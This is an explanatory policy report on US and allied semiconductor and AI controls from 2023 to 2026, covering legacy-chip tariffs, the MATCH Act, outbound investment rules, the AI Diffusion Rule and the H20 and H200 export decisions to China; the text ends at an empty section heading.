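### Why ordinary chips became a concern

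Legacy chips, made with older processes, control brakes, power supplies, medical devices and washing machines. They count as general technology under every performance test in the export rules. But around 2023, American officials began to worry that China might make so many of them that other countries would depend on its supply.

Export controls do little against this danger, because they govern what a country sells, while dependence comes from what it buys. They may even have made the problem worse. Chinese firms that could not get equipment for advanced chips had good reason to invest in older ones, and CSIS warned in its early assessment that such state-backed investment could hurt Western producers. In January 2023, for example, a state investment fund and a partner announced almost $2 billion for a legacy chip plant in Wuxi.

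The US Trade Representative opened an investigation in December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that are "unreasonable" and burden American commerce. Investigators looked at China's subsidies, state direction and market share; the legal test does not depend on a chip's speed. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) reports that China's last published targets were 56 percent of international chip sales and 80 percent of sales at home.

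They also argued that China had shown it would use other countries' dependence against them, citing its limits on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals. A more direct example came in late 2025, when a Chinese export ban interrupted carmakers' supplies of simple chips from the Dutch-based company Nexperia. A plan to win market share is weaker evidence than an actual stoppage, since many governments subsidise chipmaking and most such plans miss their targets.

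On 23 December 2025 the Trade Representative found against China and imposed an additional tariff of 0 percent. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027, and the office must announce the new figure at least 30 days beforehand. Chinese chips already faced a 50 percent tariff from an earlier case, so the decision did not immediately change what importers paid. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, observes that leaving the future rate unspecified lets President Trump adjust it as a trade truce with China nears its end.

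Even a high tariff might leave much of the dependence on Chinese chips untouched. It applies to chips, wafers and the silicon they are made from, but most legacy chips reach consumers inside other products. An American factory that imports a $1 Chinese controller pays the existing tariff of 50 cents. If a foreign factory puts the same controller into a $300 appliance, the chip tariff does not apply when the appliance enters the United States. The investigation had covered chips inside finished products, but the tariff does not. The tariff's customs categories also do not separate old chips from new ones, because they are based on function, such as memory or processing.

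### Did the small yard end?

By the end of 2024 the restrictions covered chips, memory, machines, software, parts and the work of American engineers. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (The New York Times, 2024) that the Biden administration's aim of changing the course of technological competition with China conflicted with its aim of leaving the global economic order intact. Gertz thought the administration was failing to achieve either, and expected Donald Trump's team to use the same tools with much less restraint.

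Officials answered such criticism by pointing to the gaps each addition closed. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that when she set rules she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. The Trump administration applied the same reasoning on its first day, when it ordered a search for loopholes in the existing controls.

The official account fits most of the individual steps. A limit on AI chips achieves less if China can make equivalent chips itself, and imported HBM and DUV machines make that easier. But this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Once a government has restricted a machine, it has a reason to restrict the spare parts, then the technicians who repair it, and then the components a Chinese competitor would need to copy it. The range of restricted technology can therefore grow large even if officials are right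 about every addition.

Legacy chips do not fit the official account. A tariff on the chips that control washing machines responds to a worry about supply, not to a gap in the controls on AI chips, and it could in principle extend to any product that China makes cheaply and in large quantities.

Gertz's forecast about Trump has been only partly right. The administration withdrew the permissions for foreign-owned plants, but it postponed the new chip tariff and agreed in December 2025 to allow sales to China of the H200, a far better chip than Biden's rules had allowed.

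### The MATCH Act and allied controls in late 2026

In late 2026 Japan and the Netherlands still controlled listed equipment through their own licences, and American rules remained stricter than theirs. A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would press both countries to match the American rules. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month.

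The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. An early version would also have banned sales of cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed that ban. The bill would also restrict five companies by name: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that sponsors want to stop these firms from buying tools for older plants and moving them to advanced ones.

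Under the bill, Congress would in effect stop trying to separate old uses of DUV from new ones. The sponsors propose to restrict "chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines that China cannot build for itself. Under this scarcity test, a machine would move back to the general layer once Chinese firms could make a good substitute. The test is close to the lower bound that the Stanford researchers proposed for computers in 1995, but it has no equivalent of their upper bound, which was based on the military uses a limit would prevent.

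Allies would have 150 days to match the American restrictions on selling and servicing equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their firms' products. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a servicing ban would gradually affect machines that China already owns.

The Dutch foreign ministry called such reach abroad "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that a ban would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in opposing a ban, as American toolmakers do in supporting one. Senator Pete Ricketts,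 a sponsor of the bill, complained that the current rules put "American companies last" because allied firms may sell what American firms may not.

A law would also be harder to change than a BIS rule, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the resulting controls as carved "into stone". An administration could no longer trade them away in negotiations with Beijing, which is much of the law's appeal to Congress. But BIS took a year to correct its mistake about transfer rates in the 2022 chip limits, and Congress would probably take longer to correct a similar mistake.

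In July 2026 lawmakers advanced the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and two bills on AI chips as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act too broad and said it might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to travel to Washington that week to argue against it. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill with three chip measures, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act was one of them. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote.

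## 2023 to 2026: Limits on investment abroad and revised screening at home

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies, because investors can give a start-up help that export controls don't cover. The Treasury consulted for 15 months before publishing its rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), and the restrictions didn't take effect until 2 January 2025.

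The Treasury aimed the rule at investments likely to bring advice, contacts or access to markets as well as money. It exempted most purchases of publicly traded shares because an ordinary shareholder gives a company no such help.

### Two grades of investment

The programme covers Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Americans may not make "prohibited" investments and must report "notifiable" ones to the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Notification therefore doesn't delay the deal, but it gives officials a record of where American money is going, which they can use to decide what to prohibit later.

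The rule covers share purchases, joint ventures, new factories, loans that carry a share of profits or a board seat, and some stakes in foreign funds, according to the copy of its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, 2024). An American company must take reasonable steps to stop its foreign subsidiaries from making prohibited investments. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve one either, but may recuse themselves and let colleagues decide.

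Under the original programme, investors had to work out which grade applied. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) pointed out that they could neither submit a deal for clearance nor ask for an advisory opinion. The Treasury expected them to question the company, seek written assurances and check public and commercial databases. If they didn't ask, it could treat them as though they had known the answer. This probably discourages some lawful investments too, because an investor who can't get a clear answer from a start-up may walk away.

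### The tests for chips and AI

The Treasury borrowed many of its chip limits from BIS. The table gives the main tests for what the Chinese company does.

| Activity | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Chips in the top export tier, 3A090.a | Most other chips |
| Manufacturing chips | Logic at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 or below, NAND with 128 or more layers, and some special types | Other chips |
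| Packaging chips | Advanced methods, such as stacking | Other methods |
| Making tools | Chip-design software, and machines for volume chipmaking or advanced packaging | None |
| Developing AI for particular uses | Systems designed only or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Other systems designed for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |
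| Training AI | More than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |

This programme either bans American investments in Chinese chipmakers or requires investors to report them, so it treats no chips as general technology. The rule is stricter for chipmaking machines, because the ban has no nanometre limit. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that makes machines for 28-nanometre production, but they may invest in the factory that uses them if they report it. Regulators therefore do not have to separate old from new uses of the same machine.

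An investment in a company that does anything on the notifiable list is also prohibited if the company is on the Entity List or one of several other government lists.

For AI, the numerical limits refer to the total arithmetic done in training a model, as opposed to the speed of any one chip. For a standard language model, engineers estimate this with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

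Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which makes an investment in its developer notifiable. About 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a month if they sustained 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. A hundred of them could perform 10^23 in the same time, so a fairly small company could reach that lower limit.

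The upper limit was a poor way to identify important developers. DeepSeek's V3, one of China's best models when it appeared in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the amount needed for a ban. The problem worsens as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computing.

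### Three example investments

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to buy 5 percent of a Shanghai start-up that is designing a data-centre chip. The chip is meant to perform 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,400. The investment is prohibited because this exceeds the 3A090.a limit of 4,800, even though the stake is small and the start-up hopes to sell its chips to online shops.

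The fund then considers a Shenzhen company that designs controller chips for washing machines. These are ordinary chips, so the fund may invest but must report the deal within 30 days. If the company were on the Entity List, the fund could not invest.

A third company, in Chengdu, sells timetabling software to schools. It trained its own 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, which is less than half the notification limit. Timetabling is also not one of the listed uses, so the fund can invest without telling the Treasury. If the company had used an outside model without substantially modifying it, it would not have been "developing" that model under the rule.

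### From training limits to a ban on AI investment

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The law added supercomputing and hypersonic systems (very fast missiles and aircraft) to the three original sectors. It also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries covered, along with Venezuela "as long as it remains under the Maduro regime", according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

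The act addressed one of investors' main complaints by directing the Treasury to set up a process for confidential feedback on whether a planned deal is prohibited, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted. It also authorised $150 million a year for two years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with the fiscal 2025 budget of about $45 million for CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment in the United States.

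On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the act. They would ban American investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever its use or training compute. Investment in the Chengdu software company would go straight from unrestricted to prohibited. Congress had not required this, since it listed AI systems under both grades, as a chart by the law firm Pillsbury shows, and left the Treasury to set the technical tests.

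Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI development, which has made it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. The definition of an AI system would cover agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. A flat ban avoids the measurement problem, but it no longer separates advanced models from others. The Treasury could instead have lowered the limits or made more systems notifiable.

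Other parts of the proposal would also move technologies into the restricted layer:

- Investments in high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and optical components for AI data centres would become prohibited.
- Biotechnology would become a prohibited field covering many drugs, biofuels, gene-sequencing equipment and brain-computer interfaces. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to start by asking mostly for notifications, and observes that most of these bans have no technical threshold.
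- A notifiable investment would become prohibited if the company was on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies or a planned list of biotechnology companies of concern.

The Treasury also wants to cover companies that move their headquarters out of China. In 2025 it examined an investment by the American fund Benchmark in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. According to Rhodium, the Treasury struggled to justify the review. Under its proposal, coverage would depend on where a company mainly does business and whether a Chinese person can direct its management, so moving headquarters abroad would no longer be enough to avoid the rules.

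Accounts differ on the exemption for small investments. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says small investments would be exempt from notification but still subject to the bans.

Comments were due by 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the old tests remain in force, and the proposed rules would not be retroactive, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

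### Reviewing foreign buyers

Governments also changed how they review foreign investment at home. In September 2022, President Biden told CFIUS to consider supply chains, technological leadership and the combined effect of several small investments in one industry. A November 2024 rule raised the maximum fine for many violations from $250,000 to $5 million. In February 2025, President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on those linked to China.

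Screening decisions often concern technology that export controls would not restrict, because the buyer of a factory gets engineers, know-how and control over supply that the buyer of a chip does not. In November 2022 Britain ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh plant making older chips. That month Germany also blocked Elmos from selling a plant of this kind to a Chinese-owned buyer. In January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo, a company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up chip assets it had bought from the American firm Emcore for about $3 million.

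The EU's 2019 regulation let member states go without a screening system. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a revision that requires every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive fields, including military and dual-use goods, semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The revision also covers purchases that a foreign investor makes through a subsidiary inside the EU.

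The EU has been much more cautious than the United States about restricting outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, including deals made since 2021. The recommendation is not binding and bans no deals. The Commission wanted the results of these reviews before deciding whether it needed restrictions.

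Japan tightened its exemption for passive shareholders in May 2025. Investors can no longer use it if a foreign law or agreement obliges them to help a government gather intelligence. The rule names no country, but China's 2017 intelligence law imposes such a duty. A Chinese fund may therefore have to file in advance even if it has no plan to influence the company.

### Keeping know-how in South Korea and Taiwan

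South Korea and Taiwan restrict the technology their companies take abroad, and they worry about losing know-how to allies as well as to China. In South Korea, companies that developed a listed "national core technology" with state research money need approval to export it or to sell themselves to a foreign buyer. Companies that developed one without state money must report such plans, and the government can stop them if they threaten national security.

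South Korea's list includes know-how for making DRAM at around 30 nanometres and below, while the American limit for advanced DRAM is 18 nanometres. South Korea therefore protects some memory technology that the United States considers ordinary. Its government can also add a technology to the list while a deal is under way, as it did in 2021 with display chips made by Magnachip, which had already agreed to sell itself to a Chinese investment firm. American officials also objected, and the companies abandoned the sale.

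Taiwan sets its limit relative to each Taiwanese chipmaker's most advanced process, called N. Under the "N-1" rule, the company's foreign plants must use a process at least one generation older. In March 2025 the minister Liu Chin-ching confirmed that the rule applied to TSMC's new American plants (TVBS News, *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment*, 2025). Taiwan later considered requiring a gap of two generations, or "N-2", which Tom's Hardware thought could slow TSMC's expansion in the United States.

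If the generations are 5, 3 and 2 nanometres and 2-nanometre chips are already in production at home, N-1 allows 3-nanometre plants abroad and N-2 allows only 5-nanometre ones. The date on which the gap is measured matters as much as its size. In March 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry approved 3-nanometre production at TSMC's second plant in Kumamoto, Japan. The plant is due to open in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). TSMC plans to start mass production of its 1.4-nanometre process that year, which would put Kumamoto two generations behind.

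Taiwan's rule is the kind of "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected for American export controls. As TSMC improves its factories at home, the rule lets it take better processes abroad without officials revising a threshold. The rule is meant to keep the most advanced production in Taiwan, while the United States wants part of it in Arizona.

Taiwan's government also reviews companies' investments abroad. Companies previously needed approval for such investments above NT$1.5 billion, about $46 million. Amendments to the review law passed in April 2025 let officials also consider the country, industry and technology, and the risk to national security or economic development (Taipei Times, 2025). Between December 2020 and September 2026, the economics ministry approved $44 billion of TSMC's investments in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S.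 investments since 2020*, 2026). That is about 17 percent of the $265 billion the company plans to invest in Arizona.

So far the government has used the review more to set conditions than to refuse approval. When TSMC enlarged its American plans in July 2026, the cabinet spokesperson, Lee Hui-chih, said that Taiwan respected the company's decision but would keep the most advanced technology and the largest manufacturing capacity at home. TSMC was then building 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan, according to yam News's *台積電擴大對美投資* (2026).

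### What the American limits have changed

The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its programme. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that they came from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. The figure counts investments that people made and reported, not those they abandoned. There is no official list of blocked deals because investors have to rule out prohibited ones themselves.

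A fall in venture investment also can't be attributed to the rule without more evidence. American venture investment in China had dropped far below its 2018 peak by 2022, a year before Biden's order, as China tightened its control of technology companies and relations with Washington worsened. Sequoia, one of the largest American investors in Chinese start-ups, announced in June 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business. The restrictions did not exist yet, though Sequoia may have expected them. The Chinese business continued to invest under a new name, HongShan.

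Opponents of the limits argue that American money is a small part of what Chinese companies can raise, and easy to replace. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, about 37 percent of the total, but that includes money from other investors, so the American share was lower by an unknown amount.

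Supporters reply that the money matters less than what comes with it. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". The Georgetown figures offer some support, since the average deal with an American investor raised well over twice as much as the average deal without one. American backing may have attracted other investors, but Americans may also have chosen companies that were already doing well. The figures can't separate these explanations.

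DeepSeek is a strong counterexample because it developed V3 with money from its founder's Chinese hedge fund, showing that a Chinese company could become a leading AI developer without an American venture investor. The reply is more convincing for young companies that need foreign customers or experienced managers than for established ones with rich domestic backers.

Foreign investors can offer some of the same help. Rhodium reports concern that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while European competitors kept it. It expects Washington to use trade deals to press other governments to match its rules. Even without matching rules abroad, the proposal would require an American executive at a European company to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal he or she directed.

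## 2025 to 2026: Country tiers, then negotiated chip sales to China

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. Until then, BIS had required one only for China and other countries where it feared diversion. BIS was trying to influence where companies everywhere built large AI data centres.

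The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before firms had to comply with most of it. The administration then began negotiating over which chips China could buy.

### Three groups of countries

The worldwide requirement applied to chips in the top export tier, 3A090.a. BIS would treat a shipment according to its destination and where the buyer was headquartered. The table follows the law firm King & Spalding's guide, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

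| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UK | No licence for companies based in the group, if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies outside it |
| Most other countries | Including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Presumption of approval up to a national quota, then refusal |
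| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Presumption of denial |

BIS had previously used TPP to rate single chips, but for the quotas it added up the TPP of all the chips a country received. Every country in the middle group, including India and Malta, had the same import quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s (790 million ÷ 15,832). BIS could double the quota for a government that gave the United States security assurances.

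Each buyer could also import chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These purchases did not count towards the quota, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

CSIS argues that the quotas would have shrunk as chips improved, because 790 million TPP would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But the total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, so the quotas would have shrunk only relative to what leading developers use. That would still have mattered, because the computing demand of large models is growing so quickly.

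According to CSIS, the aim was to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the most advanced models, which the rule defined as those trained with 10^26 operations. The quota alone could not have done this, because a single cluster of all 49,900 H100s, sustaining 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS therefore also relied on conditions for the companies that owned the largest clusters.

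### Data centres and model weights

A company from the allied group could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power within the allied group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips would not count against that quota.

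Companies from the middle group could apply for a separate authorisation in each country. Each authorisation allowed about 100,000 H100s or the equivalent by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. In return, companies had to meet American standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting, account for their chips twice a year and reduce their reliance on Chinese suppliers. They also needed permission to train a model using more than 10^26 operations outside the allied group. A company that accepted these terms could have over six times as many chips as the national quota allowed, so the quota also put pressure on companies to accept them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how BIS gained this leverage by restricting chips everywhere and then offering exemptions.

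The rule also contained the first US export controls on AI model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them gets the model's abilities without needing the chips that trained it, so limits on chip exports are much less useful if companies can export the weights freely.

The control covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules. BIS would normally block their transfer to companies from outside the allied group. Unpublished models less powerful than the best published model were exempt. CSIS points out that a developer could escape the control by publishing its model's weights, which would also make them available to China.

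### The argument over tiers

BIS worried that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could assist cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It wanted developers to train and store such models where theft and misuse were less likely. The rule was also meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries. CSIS explains that smugglers would have fewer chips to buy if there were fewer spare ones in circulation.

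The White House also had a commercial reason. It wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. But a quota that stops customers from buying more American chips works against this aim, unless they have no other supplier. In early 2025 they mostly had none, since CSIS judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind Nvidia and unable to fill the gap soon.

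Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule without success. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and complained that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The rule did control the fastest gaming cards, but they remained eligible for a licence exception in most of the world.

The country limits mattered more to Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS expected that investment to exceed the 7 percent limit. Malaysia's data centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that. Supporters of the rule saw ByteDance's share as a reason to limit Malaysia, though Malaysia's government could reply that most of the planned capacity was for other customers.

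European governments objected that the rule split the EU. Ten members were in the allied group and 17 were not, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. Goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market, but a German company that bought chips under the allied exception would have had to promise not to transfer them to a Polish one. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports members' concern about this. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

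For most countries, any damage would have come later. The Polish research institute PISM expected no noticeable effect at first but feared for Poland's ability to develop advanced models (*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Some countries would have gained. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any of these chips, and the rule would have let them import small quantities without one.

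Critics also feared that the rule would push countries towards China. Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* argues that Chinese firms could offer cheaper AI without such restrictions, even before China could match American chips. CSIS thought some countries might instead develop their own technology, good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. These predictions are plausible but untested, because the quotas never came into use.

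In April 2025, CNAS (2025) suggested a compromise that would have kept limits for countries rich enough to overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while making small purchases easy for everyone else. This would have avoided the oddity of giving Malta and India the same quota, but it would have singled out two governments that Washington was courting.

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations. Licence requirements remained in force for China and other higher-risk countries,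 and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just outside the 2023 limits. Without changing the published thresholds, the US government told Nvidia directly in April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of communication with other chips. The 2023 limits had not restricted these two features, in which the H20 was strongest.

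Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and the parts it had agreed to buy. The H20 had complied with the published limits for more than a year, and Nvidia could not have learned from the rule that the government would stop H20 sales.

The government changed its mind within three months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China, in Nvidia's case the H20. Nvidia later told investors that officials expected the payment but had not published a regulation requiring it.

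The sales turned out to involve little money. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter to October 2025 assumed no H20 sales to China (S&P Global, 2025). Actual H20 sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, so a 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed politics and growing competition in China for the missing orders. Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying the chip.

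### The H200 decision

In November 2025 Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest generation of chips, Blackwell. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, Hopper, and that the United States would receive 25 percent. BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule that moved exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

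To get this review, an exporter has to certify that the sale meets a list of conditions:

- **US supply:** Sales to China may not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume:** The computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same model since its launch.
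- **Testing:** An independent laboratory, based in the United States and with no financial interest in the sale, has to test a sample from each shipment there.
- **Buyers:** The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, weapons programmes or organisations on the Entity List, and such users may not reach them over a network either.
- **Security:** The exporter has to describe how the buyer will protect the chips and check its own customers, and name any remote users from China and seven other places.
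- **Cloud services:** A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer weights trained on them to users the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The volume limit is a number of products in the rule's introduction but an amount of TPP in the binding text. The two measures give the same limit when the chips are identical. For example, if Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China.

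This limit also makes it harder to design chips around BIS's thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. Because the export allowance is half of a chip's American total, a chip made only for China has an allowance of zero. BIS had spent three years dealing with chips designed around its thresholds before it tied exports to American sales.

The supply condition is harder to apply. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, argued that BIS could not approve any H200 sale in good faith because American demand for AI chips far exceeded supply (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*). CNAS (2026) later found that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, which is unusual for ageing computer hardware and supports Warren's point about demand. BIS still approved sales, so it must have read the condition less strictly than she did.

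### Five chips against the two limits

The table tests five chips using their published specifications. Chips have to be below both limits to qualify.

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (must be below 6,500) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Below both |
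| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Below both |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both |

The H100 meets both of the new policy's technical tests, though some commentary has placed it outside the policy. It uses the same computing chip as the H200 with less and slower memory, as *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains.

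BIS seems to have set the limits well above the specifications of Nvidia's H200 so that AMD's MI325X would also qualify, while almost everything faster would not. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which puts it less than half a percent below the TPP limit. The policy also limits memory bandwidth, which the 2022 and 2023 limits did not cover, but every Hopper chip in the table is within that limit.

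The H20 is well below both limits, but Nvidia made it for China, so it would have few American shipments to count towards the volume allowance. Its TPP is also too low for 3A090, so its licence requirement came from a separate government demand in April 2025.

### How the 25 percent charge works

The government collects its share as an import tariff, although it had announced a payment on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before selling them to China, because BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and requires testing there. Nvidia owes a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains.

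The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported to China. Importers can't reclaim the tariff when they export the chips, though Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) suggests that they might avoid it through a procedure for goods that enter temporarily for testing.

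The tariff's technical definitions are narrower than the export limits. One range covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The other range includes the MI325X. The H100 has the right TPP for the first range, but its memory bandwidth is too low. Under these definitions, an exporter could apply to send H100s to China under the same policy as H200s without owing the 25 percent tariff.

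A tariff avoids two legal obstacles, at least in form. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Taking a direct share of Nvidia's sales, as agreed in August 2025, is hard to reconcile with either rule. But the tariff relies on a law against imports that threaten national security, and these chips enter the country only for laboratory testing before export.

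### Sales and the November halt

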